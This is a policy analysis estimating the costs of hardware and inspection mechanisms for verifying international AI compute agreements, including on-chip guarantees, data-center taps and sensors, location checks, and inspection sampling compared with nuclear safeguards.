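*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called a flexHEG, which includes a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, and could sign statements about the chip's work or block work that breaks agreed rules. Outsiders could examine the processor's design without learning the chipmaker's secrets.

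One reason a guarantee processor needs to be more than a simple meter is that running totals can count the same operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but two simple running totals could add up to 5,000 because they would count the first 2,000 twice. Each guarantee processor would therefore keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a record for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips exchange.

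Encrypting the data is more expensive. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with what an H100 can do:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ operations per second

Encrypting everything an H100 sends over its ordinary connection to the rest of the server would take about 0.5% of its computing power. Encrypting the fast links between GPUs would take about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to and from its memory would take about 11%. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, those shares are worth about $170, $1,000 and $3,700 per chip. Dedicated circuits could encrypt the data more efficiently, and the H100 already has some for its ordinary connection. These figures cover only encryption, and a processor that inspects the data may cause other delays.

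Studying existing processors would take 2–4 person-years, and designing the new one would take another 10–40. At $350,000 per person-year, the design work would cost $3.5–14 million, excluding manufacturing. Petrie and Aarne put the whole research program at $10–100 million, which would pay for a tamper-evident enclosure, a modified network card to house the processor, and software that automatically checks whether a chip's work follows the rules. They assume outsiders would do the work, and think chipmakers' help could speed it up dramatically.

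### New circuits and stronger packaging

A chipmaker could also build the controls into the AI chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block would control something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data, and would stop working unless it regularly received a valid license. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them.

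A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is barely enough, because smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuits to resist attacks. If each block had to be three times as large, the total would be 1.5%. An H100's price also covers memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit, so these percentages do not translate directly into price. Placing the blocks could also complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty block could stop a customer's legitimate work.

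All these features are safer if nobody can open the hardware unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI chips would take 2–10 person-years, or $0.7–3.5 million at the same rate, with usable results in one to three years. An enclosure that responds to an intrusion by erasing its keys or destroying the chip is much harder to build, because its sensors must work when the power is off and it must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from one chip. Existing research mostly concerns low-power devices such as smartcards. Petrie and colleagues say that very strong physical security could take several years.

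Sealed enclosures also make repairs difficult. One solution is to include spare chips to make up for the few that fail. Adding 2% more chips would cost about $680 per H100. False alarms could cost more. If each chip's enclosure gave a false alarm once a century on average, an operator with 100,000 chips would have 1,000 a year. If each one destroyed an H100, replacements would cost $34 million a year.

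Well-resourced states might defeat the weaker versions of all these features, and stronger protection costs more. But CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests that tamper-evident hardware could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. Paying for some inspections could therefore avoid the much larger cost of making every chip tamper-proof.

### Calculations, guesses and adjectives

The table separates calculations that a reader can check from experts' guesses. A number is labeled "calculated" if its source gives the inputs, though those inputs may be rough.

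| Feature | Calculated | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Cost of each server (IAPS) | "Relatively cheap"; under $1 million in total (IAPS) |
| Licensing by firmware | | Three to six months' development (Petrie) |
| Security processor | Encryption takes 0.5–11% of an H100's computing power (Petrie and Aarne) | 10–40 person-years; $10–100 million for the whole program (Petrie and Aarne) |
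| New circuits | 0.5% of an H100's transistors (Petrie) | A "negligible" fraction for each block (Petrie) |
| Tamper-evident packaging | | 2–10 person-years (Petrie and Aarne) |
| On-chip features in general | | "Moderate development effort" to fill most gaps (CNAS); probably not a large percentage of the chip's price (O'Gara and colleagues) |

The adjectives are reasonable but not much use for setting a budget, because an effort that is "moderate" for Nvidia could bankrupt a startup. Ansari's figure of 18 months to four years for developing on-chip features also comes from CNAS, which says the main technical challenge is hardware security.

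Petrie and Aarne guess that data centers might consider a 1–2% cost increase from a built-in feature significant in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations require the feature, and 20% if leaders strongly support it. On a $34,000 chip, these increases come to $340–680, $1,700 and $6,800. These are guesses about how much buyers would tolerate, and the feature itself could cost much more or much less.

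### Large and small chipmakers

The same design would cost a small chipmaker far more per chip than a large one:

| Design cost | Maker selling 1 million chips | Maker selling 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 | $500 |
| $100 million | $100 | $5,000 |

A $100 million design would add $100 to the large company's cost per chip and $5,000 to the small one's. If both companies charged $34,000 per chip, those amounts would be 0.3% and 15% of the price. The small company could not raise its price by $5,000 if its larger competitor needed to add only $100. A rule that made every chipmaker develop its own security processor would therefore protect Nvidia from new competitors.

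One remedy is to share the design. Petrie and Aarne recommend an open-source processor design that any company could add to its own hardware. A small chipmaker would still have to adapt the design to its chips. If that cost $2 million, the small chipmaker would pay $100 per chip, as much as the large company would have paid for its own design.

Public money seems suitable for funding the shared design because every chipmaker would benefit. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the flexHEG reports. CNAS wants government bodies to support work that outside laboratories can do, such as designing enclosures. It expects chip companies to do the rest themselves, and proposes that the Commerce Department encourage this by promising them easier access to export markets if they add the features. Burga's plan for looser export limits would reward chipmakers similarly.

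Rivals may refuse to share, though. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a chip with two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs of countries. The chip would shut down if the processors' outputs disagreed. As an illustration, they say the second processor might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. On an H100, that would be a rise from $1,700 to $3,400, or $1.7 billion more for a million chips. In an agreement between the US and China, adding a second processor because of distrust could therefore cost far more than the original engineering.

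### Speed, redesign, testing and liability

If a feature slows a million H100s by 1%, their owners lose computing power worth $340 million at the launch price, more than three times a design cost of $100 million. The chipmaker pays for the design, while its customers bear most of the slowdown, at least until prices adjust. A chipmaker trying to save money might therefore choose a design that is cheaper to develop but slows the chips more.

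Chipmakers would also have to repeat some of the work for each new generation of chips. O'Gara and colleagues say customers often upgrade about every two years. If a quarter of a $100 million design needed redoing each time, the large company in the example would pay another $25 per chip and the small one $1,250, assuming the same sales. A processor that all data must pass through has to keep up with faster connections, while one that only takes measurements can stay the same for longer. The rules a processor checks also have to be updated as companies change how they train AI. Petrie and colleagues say this could be "expensive and slow," though they hope AI programming tools will make it cheaper.

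Independent security testing is another regular expense. Petrie wants outsiders to try to break the licensing firmware, because chipmakers may care more about keeping costs down and customers undisturbed than about security. CNAS proposes a public prize for finding security flaws in today's AI chips. For an international agreement, experts would also have to take some chips apart to check that they match the published design. Destroying 100 H100s would cost $3.4 million, plus laboratory costs. That is small for a program covering millions of chips, but each new chip model would need its own tests.

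Liability is harder to estimate. If a bad update stopped 100,000 H100s for a day, the idle hardware would cost the operator about $1.6 million, based on a purchase cost of about 65 cents an hour for each H100. The operator could lose much more in missed sales and would want compensation from Nvidia. Nvidia and the government might then blame each other, since the government ordered the feature and Nvidia wrote the code. A law that requires on-chip features should settle in advance who is liable, or each company will raise its prices to cover the risk.

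### Chips already in use

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7–3.9 years, so the whole change would take 3.7–7.9 years. This assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing quickly, and if growth slowed, older chips would stay useful for longer.

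Fast growth in computing power does not eliminate older chips that lack a new feature. Suppose every chip sold from January 2027 had the feature and total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Chips without it would account for 40% of the total after one year and 6% after three, but that 6% would still be about 50 million H100-equivalents, less whatever owners had retired. A shrinking share may be acceptable for export enforcement. But the superintelligence agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would have to cover the older chips too, because it sets a limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents.

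A firmware update is by far the cheapest way to reach these chips, because sending it to one more chip costs almost nothing. But owners may decline to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of favorable treatment in future export applications, or of keeping a chip under warranty. Owners would then pay to install and test it, including those who bought their chips before the rule existed.

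New hardware can also go into existing servers. Petrie and Aarne consider replacing the network card or the module that manages the server, or plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot. If a technician could do this in an hour per server, a data center with 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, would need 12,500 hours of work, or about six people for a year. At $200,000 per person, the labor would cost $12 per GPU. The replacement parts would probably cost much more, and large cloud companies would also have to adapt the custom software and encryption they use to run their networks.

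An attacker can separate a retrofitted part from a chip more easily than circuits inside it, so the part needs a better enclosure. Protecting it would use up some of the money saved by keeping old chips. O'Gara and colleagues still consider retrofits especially valuable, because companies keep buying large numbers of chips without monitoring features while engineers work on better ones.

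## How much logging and sealing a data center costs

Monitoring equipment outside the chips would probably cost $49–289 million for a site with 100,000 chips, or 1–6% of the site's cost. About half of that estimate is based on assumptions, because prices for several parts are hard to find. The operator could lose a similar additional amount if monitoring made the site a few percent less efficient.

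### What the equipment records and who reads it

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable that connects a data center to the outside world. Their system would work as follows:

1. The tap computes a hash of all the data that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the original data can reproduce, but nobody can work backward from it to the data.
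2. The inspectors receive only the hashes and the time of each one. The operator keeps the original data, and can watch the inspectors' cable to make sure that it carries nothing but hashes.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a separate computer cluster that both sides trust.
4. The cluster runs the declared work again. If the result has the same hash, the declaration was accurate.

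If 0.1% of the operator's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the site handled. Re-running samples is cheap, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that it gives only statistical confidence. Cryptographic proof would be stronger but cost much more. The operator also has to log how it ran each job, including the software version and how many requests it processed together, because small differences can change the result and therefore the hash.

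Taps inside the site, on the storage network, can also show which models and datasets the chips load. The links between chips carry far too much traffic to record in full, so Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests a switch that connects one cable at a time, at random, to a recording device. The trusted cluster would then compare these samples with the declared work.

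Power sensors record how much electricity each server uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using them to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing the site did. Inspectors could also look for the power pattern of a forbidden job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores this with an Nvidia H200 and current sensors from the engineering firm Amodo Design.

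Cameras show inspectors whether anyone has added, removed or rewired chips. A sealed, tamper-evident enclosure around a server does a similar job without constant watching.

The trusted cluster plays the same role as Harack and colleagues' mutually verified data center. It is the hardest part to agree on, because the operator must trust it with secrets and the inspectors must trust its results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests repeating calculations on several kinds of machine, so that neither side depends on one chipmaker's honesty.

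### Cost ratings in words

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) has the most detailed discussion of what these methods cost. It covers the implementation cost of four methods but gives a figure for only one.

That method is a classifier, a small AI model that reads everything going into and out of a larger one and flags forbidden content. They think it could work well for less than 10% of the cost of running the larger model. AI companies already use similar filters against misuse, so some of this cost would exist anyway. But 10% is a lot, since a site with 100,000 chips could need 10,000 of them to run the classifier.

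Another method is to train AI models to refuse to help anyone violate the agreement. Scher and Thiergart expect a "minimal" training cost and no extra cost when the model runs, because developers already train models to follow rules of behavior. They are unsure how much complexity this method would add, since an agreement's rules can change after training.

A third approach puts chips into small groups, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. This hampers large training runs but still lets the chips answer customers' requests. The paper proposing this calls the cost of developing the hardware "likely small," because companies could adapt existing network equipment. Physical security could be "expensive," and a badly chosen limit would make permitted work less efficient.

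The last method compares a chip's power use and network traffic with a recording of approved work. Making enough sensors could be "somewhat expensive" and take months to years, though it needs no major invention. Inspectors must also see the operator's code while making the recording, to be sure what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart call code access "extremely costly" and consider temporary access only a slight improvement.

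These ratings are hard to use in a budget, but the same report's feasibility ratings can be roughly converted into dollars. A "medium" rating means that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve the necessary innovation in a year. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per person, that would cost at most $70 million. Re-running declared work and a mutually trusted data center are both rated "medium." The first would take one to five years to design and implement, and the second one to six. Sensors are rated "high," meaning there are no major technical obstacles, and would take one to three years. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic," partly because they assume strong political support.

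Harack and colleagues likewise expect that five years of serious effort would make rules on data-center computing verifiable. Baker and colleagues list what remains to be built, including suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and small clusters that both sides can secure.

Amodo and another company, Ulyssean, have each built a small prototype for network taps. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated theirs, at about 39 megabits per second, while a site with 100,000 chips might need 320 gigabits per second. That gap is less worrying because stock exchanges already use commercial taps that handle up to 400 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Assuming five engineers for six months, that would be $875,000 at the same rate of $350,000 per engineer per year.

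### A cost sketch for one site

Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 Nvidia H100-generation chips costs about $12 million, including its share of the building. A site with 100,000 chips has about 391 such units and would cost $4.7 billion. It would have 12,500 servers with eight chips each, in about 3,100 racks, assuming four servers per rack.

| Item | Cost, $ million | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on outside connections | 0.4–0.9 | Cankaya's estimate for a site twice the size, halved; assumption: the high figure adds a backup set |
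| Disks for a year of traffic and hashes | 0.3–30 | High: Cankaya and colleagues' data volumes and disk price, with an assumed $1.15 per euro; low: assumed to be 1% of that |
| Taps on storage links | 14–39 | Cankaya's parts prices, $35,000–100,000 per unit |
| Taps on links between chips | 10–70 | Cankaya's range, from $25,000 per unit to 1.5% of the site's cost |
| Power sensors | 2.5–25 | Assumption: $200–2,000 per server |
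| Sealed enclosures | 6–63 | Assumption: $500–5,000 per server |
| Cameras | 1–3 | Assumption: one per rack, $300–1,000 each |
| Installation | 3–10 | Assumption: 2–8 hours per server at $100 an hour |
| Trusted cluster for re-running work | 12–48 | Assumption: 256–1,024 chips, at the same cost per chip as the site |
| **Total** | **49–289** | **1.0–6.1% of the site's cost, or $490–2,890 per chip** |

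The taps on outside connections are cheap, even though Cankaya allows for 100 times the expected traffic. Storing what they record could cost far more. The high figure for disks assumes that the site sends every token (a word or piece of a word) in its own message, with about 200 bytes of formatting. Bundling and compressing the data could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude. But the figure covers only the disks, not the servers to run them or any backup copies.

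The trusted cluster is large because it must be able to run the same model in the same way as the site does, even though re-running 3,200 samples takes little computing. One full unit of 256 chips seems a reasonable minimum. Several sites could share the cluster if they used similar hardware.

The cost range for tapping links between chips is wide because it depends on how deep inside the site the taps go. The low figure covers only the optical cables between units. Going further in may require replacing the parts that send and receive light. Many links within a rack are copper, and a simple splitter can't copy their signals. Cankaya expects that tapping them would require the manufacturers' help and at least a year of preparation.

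Cankaya's goal is to keep the cost of monitoring below 5% of the cost of the computing equipment it covers, and ideally below 1%. The high estimate misses that goal. A basic version with only the outside taps, disks, cameras and trusted cluster would cost $14–82 million, or 0.3–1.7% of the site's cost.

But the basic version has a serious weakness, which is that an operator could hide information in AI outputs. These outputs are not always exactly reproducible, so the trusted cluster has to tolerate small differences, and the operator could use those differences to send data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At full output, a site with 100,000 chips could leak 20 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under five days. Software that makes AI outputs exactly reproducible would mostly prevent this, and some developers already use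 it. Where developers don't use it, the more expensive taps inside the site are easier to justify.

Small sites cost more per chip to monitor. If a site with 1,000 chips, worth $47 million, had to buy its own 256-chip trusted cluster, the cluster alone would add about a quarter to the site's cost. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement may have to cover small sites too. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also expect enforcement to become more expensive as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, because more people could commit one.

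Chips that nobody can monitor may have to be turned off. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable checks let permitted work continue, which makes governments more willing to join an agreement. Even $289 million is cheap compared with losing the use of a $4.7 billion site.

### Slower links and separate servers

The equipment is mostly a one-time purchase, but lost efficiency reduces the site's output for as long as it operates. If monitoring wastes 1% of the site's capacity, the operator loses the use of $47 million worth of data center, about as much as the low estimate for all the equipment. A 6% loss would match the high estimate.

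Limits on the links between chips are the most likely cause of a large loss. Scher and Thiergart base their example on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. In ordinary training, each group of 128 chips has to send out an update for every parameter about every 6.2 seconds:

405 billion parameters × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

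A group that only answers customers needs about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less than one used for training. Newer training methods might cut training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text but would make even these newer methods about 100 times slower.

The same limit would also interfere with permitted work. Loading the model onto the chips would take 75 days, so the operator would need a way to open the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A company could not then switch models several times a day. Groups of 128 chips would also be too small for some permitted work. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has generated text with groups of 18 servers, or 144 chips.

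*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this kind of limit on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training produced 2–3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the servers, while generating text, images or video stayed below the paper's limit of one megabyte per second. But image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, more than five times what Scher and Thiergart would allow. An operator might have to give up image generation on most of its chips or negotiate a looser limit, and a looser limit would leave more room for secret training. Results from two small servers are also weak evidence about a site with thousands of servers.

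Separating AI chips from other computers is another source of waste. Many data centers also run websites, databases and other ordinary services. Scher and Thiergart note that when a site has both AI and other chips, it is hard to tell from the power supply whether it is hiding AI chips. If inspectors ordered a shutdown, ordinary services in the same building could also go down. Some sites send storage and general traffic through the same switches as AI traffic, so the operator would have to rewire the site or put taps on more cables.

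Once the computers are separate, neither part can easily use the other's spare capacity. If this left 2% of the AI site's capacity idle (an assumption), the loss would be $94 million.

### Downtime and false alarms

Even brief downtime can be expensive. Cankaya estimates that a 256-chip unit earns $100,000 a day by selling 50 billion tokens at $2 per million. But the same analysis also gives a throughput of 385,000 tokens a second, which would yield only 33 billion tokens a day, worth $67,000. Both figures assume that the operator can sell every token. A more cautious measure is the cost of the idle equipment. For the whole site, $4.7 billion spread over six years is about $2.1 million a day, compared with up to $39 million a day in lost sales.

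Assuming technicians had to turn off each unit for eight hours to install the equipment, the operator would lose $0.7–13 million. Installing it during construction or planned maintenance would avoid most of this loss.

The taps can also cause faults. The outside taps would be the site's only connection to its customers, so a failure would stop sales until a backup took over. Inside the site, a tap diverts some of the light from an optical cable, which weakens the signal that reaches the chips. Cankaya expects that diverting 10% of the light would measurably increase failures. Even a short fault on one link can interrupt a training job that uses thousands of chips.

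False alarms may be an even bigger problem. A hash can fail to match because the operator cheated, or because of a software bug or a stray cosmic ray. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement could collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, while ignoring mismatches would let cheats pass off violations as errors. The two sides would therefore have to find the usual causes of false alarms before relying on the system.

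Hardware failures could raise the cost quickly. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's experience of training Llama 3. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have 48 failures a day. Assuming inspectors stopped the affected unit for an hour each time, the operator would lose about $4 million a year in idle equipment, or up to $73 million in sales. A sensible agreement would let the operator replace the chip immediately and keep the broken one for inspection.

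### Protecting trade secrets

Sending inspectors hashes instead of data protects most secrets, but only if each hash covers enough text. If a hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the inspectors could compute the hashes of all 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by sending at least ten tokens at a time or by computing each hash over many messages, and either change would cost almost nothing.

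Storing the original data is a bigger problem. The operator would have to keep its customers' conversations for as long as inspectors might ask about them, perhaps a year. Some AI companies promise to delete conversations immediately, and they would have to break that promise or leave the market. The stored conversations would also attract hackers, and protecting them could cost more than the disks that hold them.

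Some customers want their data hidden even from the company that runs the data center. Nvidia is developing chips that encrypt data so that the operator never has the key. An operator that used this protection on a tapped link could not decrypt the traffic for the trusted cluster. It would have to turn the protection off or find a more complicated tap, and might lose hospitals, banks or governments as customers.

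The trusted cluster is the greatest risk because it would need the AI models themselves. If a model is worth $5 billion, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $50 million, as much as the low estimate for all the equipment. The 1% and the $5 billion are both assumptions, but an operator that assumed a much higher figure for either would care more about the cluster's security than about the price of taps and sensors.

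Human access creates a similar burden. Inspectors who see an operator's code while recording the power pattern of approved work could take its secrets home. Scher and Thiergart suggest these inspectors might have to live at the site, with limited contact with their own country, until what they learned is out of date. That could take from a few months to two years.

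## How much inspectors cost, and how they compare with remote checks

Inspecting chips in person needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think it could begin immediately if data centers let the inspectors in. The main cost is the inspectors' time. BIS's enforcement unit spends roughly $400,000 a year per position. At $400,000, an inspector who works 45 weeks a year costs about $8,900 a week. A visit that takes two people a week, including travel and writing the report, costs about $17,800.

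Inspectors cost very little compared with the value of a large site. The biggest system in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and its hardware cost $7 billion. But there are many smaller sites, and inspectors have to keep going back because a smuggler can move the chips the day after a visit.

### The Georgetown simulation

The main comparison of inspectors with remote checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It considers five ways of finding out where a chip is: visiting it, having the owner mail it in, inspecting it by video, using inventory software, and locating it electronically. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only visits and ping-based location checks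 met all four criteria.

None of the other methods was secure enough. Video, for example, costs less than a visit but is easier to fake. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what the two remaining methods would cost in each and how many diverted chips they would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that visits never detected more diverted chips per dollar than location checks. The team concludes in its report that location checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that their advantage would grow as companies deploy more chips.

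A simple example, separate from the CSET model, shows why location checks do so well. Suppose 500 servers send the pings, at the higher prices that IAPS gives, and ten people run the system:

- servers: $11.25 million over three years, or $3.75 million a year
- staff: 10 × $400,000 = $4 million a year

The total of $7.75 million a year would pay for about 436 week-long visits. Assuming the exported chips were spread over 2,000 sites, inspectors could visit 22% of the sites once a year, while the servers could ping every working chip every day. If the number of sites doubled, the servers would cost about the same, but inspectors would need twice the budget to visit the same share.

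In this example, visits would detect more only if smugglers could fool about four in five location checks. None of CSET's 10 million scenarios favored visits, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on a single favorable assumption. But the scenarios are combinations of assumptions, so the result could still be wrong if smugglers find a trick that none of them includes.

The cost of location checks also depends on where the chip signs its replies. According to the R Street Institute, CSET found that ordinary software is the cheapest option but the least secure. New hardware is the most secure, but it cannot cover chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise.

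Under CSET's proposal, BIS would not require location checks immediately. It would let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The third party would have to be paid, so a chipmaker's offer to run the system for free would not cover the whole cost of this design.

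### What location checks leave for inspectors

CSET's simulation concerns smuggling, so it does not show that location checks are better value for monitoring what chips do. A chip used for a forbidden training run in an approved data center would pass every location check, however much was spent on the checks, because it is where it should be.

Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too imprecise to reliably distinguish two data centers in the same city, so someone could move chips from an approved company to a forbidden one nearby without changing the result.

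Some chips may need inspectors for technical reasons. Nvidia says the attestation that its Fleet Intelligence tool relies on works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, which leaves out the H100. Voltgrid News says well-resourced adversaries might be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. IAPS points out that chips in transit or in a warehouse are usually switched off, so location checks provide little information about them. Inspectors can check for these chips in person by opening their crates.

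A failed location check is only a lead, and CSET wants inspectors to follow it up. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites. If unexplained failures led to 300 visits a year, the visits would cost $5.3 million, more than the 500 servers would. A budget for location checks that omits these visits leaves out much of the cost.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

Inspectors do not have to find every chip on an operator's list. They can choose some at random and ask to see them. If a share p of the chips is missing, each choice has a probability of 1 − p of finding the chip in place, and n choices all do so with a probability of (1 − p)^n. To have a probability q of finding at least one chip missing, inspectors need to check:

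n = ln(1 − q) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 95% probability when 1% of the chips are missing, that is 299 chips. The number rises quickly as the missing share falls:

| Share of chips missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula leaves out the size of the site, which matters slightly in practice because inspectors would not check the same chip twice. If 1% of the chips were missing, inspectors would need about 258 checks at a site with 1,000 chips and 298 at a site with 100,000.

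CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates that an inspector needs less than ten minutes to check a chip. At ten minutes each, 299 chips would take 50 hours, or a little over three days for two people. The same $17,800 visit could therefore cover either site, at about 18 cents per chip for the large site and $17.80 per chip for the small one. Inspecting a million chips once would cost $178,000 if they were at ten large sites and $17.8 million if they were at 1,000 small ones.

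The cost of inspections therefore depends mainly on the number of sites and visits. A new hall with 50,000 chips adds little to the cost if inspectors already visit the site, but 50 new sites with 1,000 chips each add $890,000 per round of visits.

The advantage disappears if inspectors need to find a small fixed number of missing chips, such as the 16 H100-equivalents that the proposed superintelligence agreement would leave unmonitored. To have a 95% chance of noticing 16 H100s missing from a site with 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 17,000, taking 2,800 hours. Cameras or seals would probably be a better use of money in that case.

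Random sampling also depends on the operator being unable to prepare for it. An operator that knew which chips the inspectors would ask for could borrow them back for the day. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends random timing and short notice, and suggests that inspectors watch the exits to stop anyone moving chips into a room they have already checked. Watching several exits takes more than two people, so a visit to a large site could cost several times $17,800.

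### Baker's comparison with nuclear safeguards

Baker also roughly estimated how the burden of AI inspections would compare with that of the IAEA's nuclear inspections. For an agreement on large-scale AI training in data centers, Baker concluded that direct inspection costs would be lower than the IAEA's or "roughly similar," meaning less than ten times as large. Based on the IAEA's safeguards budget, an AI inspectorate could cost more than €1 billion a year and still count as "roughly similar."

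The calculation has three parts, none of them in dollars:

- **Inspections.** The IAEA carried out 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000, and presumably far fewer had leading AI chips.
- **Items examined.** The IAEA checked 25,000 seals a year. Baker added 140,000 other items, by assuming that inspectors took inventories at 80% of 700 facilities and examined 250 items at each. For AI, Baker assumed a world with 2.5 billion chips, in which a serious violation took 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. A 90% chance of detection would require inspectors to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips.
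- **Interrupted work.** Nuclear power makes up 0.4% of the world economy. If each plant lost two days a year to inspections, the loss would be 0.002% of world output. Baker assumed that each chip examined would put 100 chips out of use for a day, and that AI chips produced the entire world's output. The loss would then be 0.006%.

The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, which makes the conclusion more convincing. Baker still calls the numbers "extremely rough."

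An updated estimate can start from a stock of AI chips equivalent to roughly 50 million H100s by the end of 2026, which assumes the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate given by Epoch AI. The table also includes the 86 large sites in Epoch AI's data-center explorer and an assumed 900 smaller ones.

| | IAEA | Baker's AI scenario | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 2,900 | 100–1,000 large data centers to inspect | 2,832, if inspectors visit the 86 large sites monthly and the other 900 twice a year |
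| Items examined a year | 165,000 | 58,000–580,000 chips | 1,150–11,500 chips |
| Output lost to inspections | 0.002% of the world economy | 0.006% of the world economy | 0.006% of AI computing, or about $18 million |

The last column uses Baker's assumptions about violations and interruptions, and a value of 65 cents an hour for an H100. At $17,800 per visit, 2,832 visits would cost about $50 million a year and need 126 inspectors. Some visits would have to be longer. An inventory at a large nuclear facility can take ten inspectors two weeks. The same effort once a year at each of the 86 large sites would cost another $15 million.

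Inspecting AI chips currently looks cheaper than nuclear safeguards. If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the stock will reach Baker's figure of 2.5 billion in a little over three years, but the number of physical chips will grow more slowly because each new chip is more powerful.

The number of chips inspectors must examine depends more on the size of a violation than on this growth. Eighty H100s could reach the proposed superintelligence agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in a year, assuming each achieves 40% of its peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Baker assumed that a violation would take at least 10,000 chips. To have a 90% chance of catching just 80 among 50 million, inspectors would have to examine 1.4 million chips a year, almost nine times the IAEA's 165,000 items. Under Baker's assumption about interruptions, these inspections would waste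 0.8% of the world's AI computing, worth $2.2 billion a year.

Seals would reduce this work considerably. If inspectors sealed chips in units of 256, there would be about 195,000 units in the world, and anyone who misused 80 chips would have to break at least one seal. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding that broken seal if they checked 176,000 seals a year, which is about as many items as the IAEA examines. But the seals would have to prevent anyone from getting at the chips or changing what they were computing without breaking one.

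Sampling can't find chips that were never on the list. Baker proposes inspecting chip factories and permanently monitoring the chips that leave them, and using intelligence and challenge inspections to find secret data centers. These checks would add to the $50 million.

### Random visits backed by a chip registry

In 2023, CNAS proposed the cheapest staffing model. BIS would keep a registry of exported AI chips, and owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed one. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random and require their owners to present them at short notice.

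CNAS wanted 90% confidence that nobody had smuggled 10,000 or more chips in any six-month period. With a million exported chips, this takes 229 checks every six months, or about 460 a year. The number of checks grows with the number of exported chips, because the aim is to detect a fixed number of missing ones. CNAS therefore suggests checking one chip in 2,000 each year.

To save money, owners would mail the chips to one of 30 American commercial offices abroad. CNAS priced the program as follows:

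- 33 staff at $300,000 each: $9.9 million a year
- scanners and cameras: $120,000 a year
- 100 spare chips to lend to owners: $800,000 a year
- postage and handling: $200 per chip

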